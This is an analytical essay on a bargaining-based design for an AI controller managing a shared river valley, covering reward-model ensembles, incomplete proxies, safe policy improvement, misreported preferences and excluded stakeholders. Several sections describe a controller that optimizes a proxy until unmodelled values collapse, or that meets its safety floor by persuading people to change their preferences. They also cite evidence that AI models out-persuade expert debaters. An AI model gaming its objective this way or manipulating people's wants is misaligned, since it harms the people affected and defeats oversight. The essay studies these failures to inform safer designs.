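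*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares averaging an ensemble's scores with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score that any model gives, which works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the option. The other subtracts a penalty from the average, and the penalty grows with the disagreement between the models. Averaging alone isn't cautious, since a single model that greatly overrates an option can raise the average enough for the option to be chosen.

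The lowest-score rule fits an open agency design, which already requires claims about a policy to hold across a credal set of world models. Designers could also represent the farmers' preferences with a set of models and require the floor to hold under every one. If four of five models put F hundreds of points above the status quo and the fifth puts it 30 below, F fails. The rule also rejects some good policies. If the five models have independent errors and a policy truly benefits the farmers by one standard deviation of that error, all five put it above the floor only 42% of the time. And if every model overrates F, perhaps because all of them learned from questions about small changes, the lowest score is still far too high.

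The evidence on how much ensembles help is modest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce over-optimization and generalize better when their members differ from the start of training instead of only in the last stage. Some failures remained in every ensemble because all members made similar errors. In Afrin and Shihab's comparison of five reward models on school mathematics, the full ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model and overstated the quality of its picks much less. None of the cautious rules reliably beat a plain average at finding correct answers, but the test was weak because the system that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

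### What every model leaves out

Wider margins and larger ensembles deal with errors about things the models include. They do nothing for something that no model mentions.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case mathematically. In the model, the world has several attributes that people value, and because resources are limited, raising one eventually lowers another. A robot optimizes a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute outside the proxy is at its lowest possible value, because if one were any higher, the robot could take resources from it and raise the proxy a little more.

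This doesn't have to be bad, since some attributes might matter very little. But the researchers also identify exactly when it becomes disastrous. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level, and that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy for long enough will push true utility below any given level. Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the system optimizes only two of them, utility rises for a while and then falls, whichever two the designers choose. Suppose they choose revenue and engagement, which start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7. Utility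 rises from 16 to a peak of 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. If the attributes can't go below zero, it ends at 14.1, with diversity and well-being both at zero.

The same theorem applies to a bargaining solver. If nobody wants less of any attribute in the preference models, and everyone's gain is positive, the Nash product rises whenever one of those attributes rises. The product is therefore itself an incomplete proxy. The status-quo floor doesn't help, because it only stops modelled utility from falling below the status quo, and modelled utility keeps rising throughout.

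Suppose the valley has a wetland that everyone likes but nobody mentioned, because nobody imagined losing it. The controller runs policy D and can also divert w units of water from the wetland. Each unit adds a point to each side's modelled utility. In truth, the damage also lowers each side's utility by 0.05w² points.

| Water taken from the wetland | Farmers' modelled utility | Farmers' true utility |
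|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 58 |
| 10 | 68 | 63 |
| 20 | 78 | 58 |
| 30 | 88 | 43 |
| 40 | 98 | 18 |

Taking a little water does benefit the farmers. Beyond about 31 units they are worse off than under the status quo, but the model of their preferences puts them nearly 50 points above the floor and still gaining. Anyone who checked only the first ten units would have found the model's predictions broadly right.

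One advantage of bargaining over a single designer with a single proxy is that an attribute enters the calculation if even one stakeholder's model includes it, and a hundred people will probably think of more attributes than one designer would. But if only one stakeholder's model includes an attribute, the solver can compensate that stakeholder for its loss, as with the fishing village and its salmon, and the wetland's value to everyone else remains uncounted.

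In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion about objectives that score only outcomes. They call the performance that people could get without a capable AI the "contemporary value", which is close to the status quo. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed, slightly wrong objective will almost always end up far below this value, while a random or simple agent does little harm. Improving the objective enough to avoid this would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so people would have to answer an enormous number of questions. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and still produces something valuable. This supports limiting a solver's search rather than endlessly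 refining its preference models.

A more direct remedy is to keep the omitted attributes at their current levels. If the robot changes only the attributes in its proxy, and the proxy is accurate while everything else stays fixed, any gain in the proxy is a true gain. This puts the status-quo floor on the state of the world instead of on utility, and it would have saved the wetland. But, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, someone has to keep a large and unknown set of attributes constant. Dalrymple's penalty for divergence from the status quo is an attempt to do that.

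People can also update the proxy as they see results. If the robot might waste resources as well as move them, the safest course is to switch it off at once. If it never wastes anything, a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource raises true utility for a while, but people need to revise it before conditions change too much. In the wetland example, they would add the wetland to the models when the controller has taken about ten units. The controller has to act slowly enough for people to respond, and a term of several decades without renegotiation could be far too long. Combining both remedies, so that people keep choosing which attributes the robot may trade off while everything else stays fixed, leads in theory to the best possible state.

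### Departing from the baseline only where the data allow

Safe policy improvement starts from records of how a system has performed. A program is given a baseline policy, such as the rules that human operators follow, and data from its operation. It should return a new policy only if that policy is very likely to do at least as well as the baseline. If the records include the farmers' own reports of how each season went, they can show a loss that no preference model includes, as long as the farmers notice it.

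*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a method that lets a user choose a minimum performance and an error rate δ, and returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. To estimate how a new policy would perform, methods of this family weight old records by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to take the recorded actions. This becomes impractical over long periods. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, that record gets a weight of about a million.

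*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives a simpler method. The program counts how often each pair of situation and action appears in the records. If the count is below a threshold, the program copies the baseline's probability of taking that action in that situation. It optimizes only among actions with enough records.

Earlier work implies how much data would make the copying unnecessary. If the number of situations is S and the number of actions is A, each combination would need

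N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)

records. Here V is the largest possible total reward, ζ is the shortfall from the baseline that users will tolerate, and γ is the discount that makes later rewards count less. With ten situations, four actions, a discount of 0.9, a tolerated shortfall of a tenth of V and a 5% error rate, N comes to about 1.1 million. A controller that makes one decision a day would need over 3,000 years to collect that much for a single combination. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the requirement as substantial and treats copying the baseline as the practical alternative.

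We can apply this to the river by treating the choice of policy as a single action. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 records, the human managers chose the status quo 400 times, A 300 times, C and D 100 times each, B 80 times, E 20 times and F never. The baseline here is the average result of this mixture, which is 47.7 for the city and 46.0 for the farmers.

| Records needed per policy | What the program may change | Resulting mixture | Average utilities (city, farmers) |
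|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | status quo, A, C and D | 90% D, 8% B, 2% E | 61.5, 57.0 |
| 150 | status quo and A | 70% A, 10% C, 10% D, 8% B, 2% E | 49.3, 47.6 |

At the lower threshold, the program gets about as much as the Nash solver did. At the higher one, D has too few records to meet it, and nearly all of the improvement disappears. Under both, the program leaves F at its old probability of one in a million, however high F's modelled utility is, because nobody has any experience of it. A quantilizer restricts untried options in a similar way, which is a drawback of both methods for anyone hoping to end the period of acute risk from AI.

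Laroche and colleagues tested their method by training a policy on each of 100,000 randomly generated datasets and measuring both the average and the worst results. The method did better than existing ones on both measures, in a small grid world and in randomly generated problems. A variant may also drop a rarely tried action, but never take it more often. It has no proof of safety, but it was even safer in the experiments. Two competing methods relied on a safety test that failed every time, so their guarantees never applied.

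Later work has relaxed some of the restrictions. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the strict threshold with a limit on change that tightens as the data get thinner, which gives up fewer gains. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves that the guarantee still holds when the program has to infer the baseline from the records, with little loss of performance. This would help when human managers can't write down their own rules. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets the program abstain from some decisions and follow the baseline instead. In over 2,000 repetitions on artificial data, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

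Most of these guarantees apply to small problems with fixed records. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to systems that learn a world model as they act, by keeping each update close to the current policy. On a standard set of 57 Atari games, its algorithm matched or beat strong conventional ones. The ARIA thesis makes the related proposal that a controller should switch to a "backup" policy, with stronger guarantees but lower performance, whenever the safety check on its main policy fails.

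*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) comes closest to giving each stakeholder a floor. It requires the new policy to perform reliably against the baseline on every objective. The user can choose any formula for combining the objectives, so the Nash product would be allowed. In tests on artificial and real-world tasks, the method improved on the baseline and respected the constraints. It covers only finite problems with records from a single known baseline, and the researchers do not claim that the resulting policy is the best available, since safety and optimality often conflict.

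Repeating the process weakens the guarantee against accepting a bad policy. Thomas and colleagues had written that if their method runs repeatedly, the chance of ever accepting a bad policy is at most 2δ, where δ is the error rate for one round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to k × δ for k rounds and left open whether a tighter limit holds. For a controller that comes up for renewal each term with a 5% error rate, the limit is 50% after ten terms and 100% after twenty, which is no guarantee.

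## Preferences that are misreported, changed or left out

Asking more questions and widening the margins protect people only if they answer honestly, if the controller doesn't change what they want, and if it has a model of their preferences.

### Overstating the status quo

The elicitors can't observe how much the farmers value their lives without the controller, so they have to ask, and the farmers gain by overstating it. In the table, their true utility under the status quo is 40, the city reports honestly, and the solver chooses among policies A to D and lotteries over them.

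| Status quo the farmers claim | Solver's choice | True expected utilities (city, farmers) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (the truth) | 7/8 D, 1/8 B | 61.3, 57 |
| 46 | D | 60, 58 |
| 54 | half C, half D | 55, 60 |
| 58 | C | 50, 62 |
| 63 | status quo, since nothing clears the floor | 40, 40 |

By claiming that the status quo is worth 58 to them, the farmers gain 5 points and the city loses about 11. They only have to overstate how much they like their present life, and don't need to lie about anything the world model could check, such as how much water they would have. With the status quo at 58, D appears to give them no gain, as if they would give it up for any chance of C. They would actually prefer D for certain to an 80% chance of C, because D's gain of 18 is more than 80% of C's gain of 22.

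The city can exaggerate too. If it claims 65 while the farmers claim 58, no policy meets both floors, and both sides stay at 40 although D would have given the city 60 and the farmers 58. A side that can commit to its figure first has the advantage, because the other side then does best by accepting what is left.

### Pretending to be bold

Economists have mostly studied a simpler case. Suppose the two sides divide 100 units of water and get nothing if they fail to agree. The city's utility is the number of units it gets. The farmers are risk-averse, so their utility is the square root of the number they get. As in the tariff example, Nash's rule gives the risk-averse side only a third, or about 33 units. At an even split, moving one unit from the farmers to the city raises the city's utility by 2% and lowers the farmers' by only about 1%, so the product of utilities rises. The solver keeps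 moving water to the city until the two percentages match.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a party benefits from its opponent's risk aversion under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, as Kıbrıs recounts in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (2002). Risk aversion can also be a disadvantage without a formal bargaining rule. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each side chooses how tough to be, toughness raises the risk that talks collapse, and the more risk-averse side ends up with a smaller share.

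The farmers can avoid this, and get 50 units, by answering the elicitors' questions about gambles as if they didn't mind risk. When everyone knows how each party ranks the outcomes, and only attitudes to risk are private, each party does best under Nash's rule by claiming to be as little risk-averse as the rules allow, whatever the other side does. Kıbrıs credits this result to Kannai and to Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979). With a single good to divide, both sides make this claim and the result is an equal split. Designers have to limit what people can declare, because if the farmers could claim to enjoy risk, with a utility equal to the square of their water, they would get 67 units.

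When people can also lie about how they rank the outcomes, no single lie is always best. But Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that in some equilibria two parties dividing several goods can still end up where they would have if each had received the same budget and bought what they truly wanted at market prices. Kıbrıs extends results of this kind to more parties and to public goods, which everyone shares in the same amount, assuming that everyone prefers having some of each good to having none of one. He also gives a public-good example without that assumption, in which lying leads to an outcome that both parties could improve on, although the example uses a rule that jumps abruptly from one party's favourite to the other's.

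A controller's policy resembles a public good because the whole valley lives under it, so the less reassuring results matter here. The equal splits also depend on everyone lying equally well. A government could use its own AI analysts to work out the best lie, leaving a village that answered honestly worse off.

### Honesty at the cost of compromise

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, when there are at least three options and people submit only rankings, plain random dictatorship is the only kind of lottery rule that never rewards a lie and never picks an option that everyone likes less than some other option.

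But it ignores compromises. Suppose B left the farmers at 40 and C left the city at 40. A fair draw between B and C would give the city 55 and the farmers 51 on average, while D gives the city 60 and the farmers 58. A rule that reliably picks D needs information on how strongly each side feels about its second choice, and people can lie about that.

Dalrymple's proposal starts from the draw and then has the stakeholders bargain for something better, which brings back the incentive to misreport. The floor also creates this incentive. If the farmers claim a status quo of 62, C is the only policy that meets the floor, so the city has to choose it even if it wins the draw.

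### Changing what people want

A controller could also satisfy the floor by changing the preferences of the people the floor protects. Suppose it runs policy E, which the farmers value at 38, and a campaign then persuades them that they never needed so much water, so they now value E at 45. E then meets the floor under their new preferences, although it would fail under their old ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that shape what people come to want.

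In the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems*, one reader described an extreme version, in which AI-powered persuasion makes everyone "effectively insane". The reader thought this was among the hardest catastrophes to specify formally. To check whether an argument is misleading people, a designer would need a complete account of human values or of sound philosophical reasoning, and nobody has either.

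Dalrymple answered that the superintelligent planner submits only a proof that its policy meets the specification, and never argues with people about values. People settle questions of value earlier, while drafting the specification, with help from AI assistants that are not smarter than humans. He relies on the divergence penalty and deep uncertainty about people's behaviour to steer the planner away from propaganda.

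The reader asked how a controller under those limits could still do its job, and only another commenter replied. This commenter suggested that the controller may not need to persuade anybody if governments have already agreed to follow the plan, and that a short term leaves it little reason to try to change people's values, though some influence is inevitable. These conditions make deliberate propaganda less likely, but they don't prevent unintended influence, such as a controller making farm work so easy that the farmers' children grow up wanting different things.

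Dalrymple's answer is weaker on the drafting stage, because an assistant can be more persuasive than people without being smarter than them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

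The models' advantage in persuasion seems to come from the volume of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, they made about 12, and their lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false.

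An elicitor that helps a farmer put his wishes into a formal language has a similar conversation with him. If it led the farmers to value E at 47 instead of 38, a solver limited to single policies would choose E over D, by 385 to 360. That 9-point shift is smaller than the average effect the AI models had in those experiments, although the experiments measured agreement rather than utility, and opinions about British policy may be easier to change than opinions about one's own farm.

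Designers could take two fairly easy precautions. One is to hold elicitors to human speed and length, although the coached debaters still moved opinions by almost 10 points at that pace. The other is to ask people again much later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people five to ten months after their conversations, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A preference that lasts a year is more likely to be the person's own. But these figures are for a single conversation, and a controller or its assistants might talk to the same people every day.

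### Before or after

If the floor uses the preferences people had before deployment, a controller can't meet it by persuading them to change those preferences. But the floor may then reflect views they no longer hold. Over decades, some farmers will retire, some will learn to like a new crop, and their children will have opinions of their own.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several ways in which preferences change. People learn facts, reflect, drift, choose to become different, or adapt to bad conditions. If someone has only learned more, an AI system can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. That doesn't help with a farmer who has resigned himself to dry fields, because his new preferences are no better informed than his old ones. Satisfying only current preferences invites manipulation, and combining a person's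 past, present and future selves requires a weight for each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues know of no obvious way to separate legitimate from illegitimate change.

A cautious rule would require a policy to clear the floor by both the preferences people have before deployment and those they have afterward. E would fail because the farmers objected to it beforehand, and so would a policy they welcomed but later regretted. The solver can't run the second test in advance without predicting in detail how the policy will change people, which Dalrymple's design deliberately avoids. It therefore has to use the preferences people have before deployment, leaving the second test until the term ends.

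### People without a model

A stakeholder without a preference model has no floor. Suppose a hill village above the river isn't part of the bargain, and a new policy takes its spring. The city gets 80, the farmers get 70, and the village falls from 40 to 10. The product of the two gains is 1,200, above D's 360, so the solver chooses this policy. A floor for the village would have ruled it out, so the city and the farmers both have a reason to keep the village out of the bargain. The minimum standard of living that davidad wants in the safety check would still protect the village. That is a strong reason to put such a minimum outside the bargain, where it doesn't depend on who is included.

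Kolly and Segerie leave open who speaks for each stakeholder and with what weight, and these choices affect the result even when nobody is left out. If a national government represents the whole valley with one model that averages the city and the farmers, the status quo is worth 40 and E is worth 66.5, more than any other policy. The solver then picks E, which puts the farmers below the status-quo floor even though the average is well above it.

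Nash's rule treats all parties alike, so how people are divided into parties also sets their weights. If the city registers as two boroughs with identical preferences, its weight effectively doubles, and the solver picks B instead of D. If the farmers register as four cooperatives and the city stays whole, the solver picks C. The floor doesn't depend on these weights. A coalition could give a floor to everyone its policy affects and bargaining weight only to its members, but this would create more vetoes.

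**Future people.** The floor compares a person's life with the controller to the same person's life without it. But a policy that moves towns also changes who meets whom and which children are born, so many future people would exist only with the controller or only without it. This is called the non-identity problem. A designer could instead set a floor for whoever lives in the valley in 2080 and appoint somebody to defend it. Deciding how much weight to give future people is harder, because if each counted as one party, they could outnumber everyone alive, and their appointed representatives would control the bargain.

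Kolly and Segerie's list of possible stakeholders doesn't name animals. The salmon in the earlier example counted only because a fishing village cared about them, and the city could buy the village's consent to their disappearance. If the salmon had their own model, covering water temperature and flow, money could not compensate them and the policy would fail. But somebody would have to write that model and choose which species get one, and a valley has thousands of species with conflicting needs.

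**People who refuse to take part.** In an ordinary negotiation, refusing brings about the fallback, but here the coalition can go ahead without the person who refused. Leaving that person out removes their floor, while treating refusal as a veto lets anyone stop the project. Inferring their preferences from their behaviour would go against their wishes and protect them only to the extent that the inference is accurate. The least bad option may be a floor on their circumstances instead of their utility, so that the controller leaves their land, water and income at least as good as they would have been without it. This still doesn't address the objection of anyone who opposes the controller's existence.

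### Should anyone aggregate preferences?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to combining people's preferences into one target at all. They argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, often while making a decision. Some of those values may not be comparable, so no single number describes them. What people report also depends on the question. Users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, yet think, all things considered, that it shouldn't write them.

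They add that inferring and optimizing everyone's preferences centrally would be computationally intractable and would concentrate enormous power, and that no developer has an incentive to do it impartially. They propose instead many AI systems, each following norms that the people affected have negotiated for its role, such as traffic rules for self-driving cars.

This criticism applies most directly to adding up people's utilities. Nash's rule doesn't require a common scale for different people's utilities, and the design's floor is meant to make joining worthwhile for self-interested parties, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want. They grant that an agreement may be fair if everyone gains relative to a fair starting position and the parties are treated symmetrically. But they lean towards a stricter standard, under which an AI system's goals need a justification that nobody can reasonably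 reject. Most of the preferences in Dalrymple's plan are prohibitions, which are close to norms, and the plan's later move to one domain at a time brought it closer to their view.

The point about comparability is a more serious problem. Suppose a farmer can't say whether she would trade her family's graveyard for reliable water, and the most we can say is that D is worth somewhere between 35 and 70 to her, against 40 for the status quo. D fails if the floor requires it to be clearly at least as good as the status quo, but passes if the floor requires only that it not be clearly worse. The second floor would also allow policies that take away something people hold sacred. The designers would have to choose between these two floors, and a model that gives every policy a single number hides that choice.

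Social choice theorists see the problem differently. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes alignment as finding fair principles for including the different values people hold, and argues that formal axioms reveal how existing methods fail to do this. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) makes the same case in its title. This suggests a reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which is that people disagree about norms too, so negotiating norms also requires a rule for settling disagreement.

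Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of every outcome, which seems right. They also point out that people can use separate AI systems where one person's system barely affects anyone else. That doesn't work for people who share a river, because their systems would affect each other. They could agree on a norm that nobody loses water without consent, but this is also a kind of floor, and someone would still have to choose among the several policies that satisfy it.

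### Review, records and renewal

The design has three safeguards that might catch these failures: a stakeholder review, a version history for preference models, and a time limit.

The review can catch a mistake that most voting stakeholders notice. It is much weaker against lies, because the city can see that the solver chose C but can't see that the farmers overstated their status quo. The city also has a reason to approve, since voting no would leave it at 40 instead of 50. People without a seat have no vote, and people whom an assistant has persuaded will approve. Listeners judged the accuracy of AI models' claims poorly, so short reports that voters have time to check would be safer than long ones.

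davidad planned a version control system for preference models, like the one for the world model, to track edits and record which stakeholders have reviewed each piece. If the farmers' status quo jumps from 40 to 58 just after policy C appears on the list, everyone can see the edit. Locking the preference models before the search for policies starts would prevent edits timed this way, though it wouldn't stop farmers from exaggerating from the beginning. The edit history also records what people wanted before they met the controller, which is needed for the test by old and new preferences.

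Errors can also arise when the world model gains a new concept, because someone has to rewrite the preference models to fit it. For example, if the modellers split "water" into river water and groundwater, and the rewrite counts only river water in the farmers' preferences, the farmers' floor drops even though their preferences haven't changed.

The time limit lets people correct mistakes and add stakeholders they forgot, but Dalrymple's list makes this conditional on a specification good enough that most people remain "physically and mentally intact". Renewal is supposed to limit the damage from manipulation, yet it works only if manipulation hasn't already gone too far. Kolly and Segerie's example of a one-week term also fits badly with the evidence on persuasion, because the next round of elicitation would come while any effect was near its strongest. The elicitors would therefore need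 to compare each answer with records from months earlier.

Short terms also make bluffing less risky. If the farmers claim 63 and the talks fail, they get 40 for one week instead of the 57 that honesty would get them. If they then claim 58, they get 5 points a week more than they would by being honest, and they recover the loss in the fourth week. With a ten-year term, the same failed bluff would leave them at 40 for ten years.

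Renewal also brings back the problem of choosing a baseline for people who join late. If the hill village wins a seat after the first term, a floor based on present conditions starts from 10 instead of 40. Basing the floor on conditions before the first term could mean taking the spring back from the people who now depend on it.
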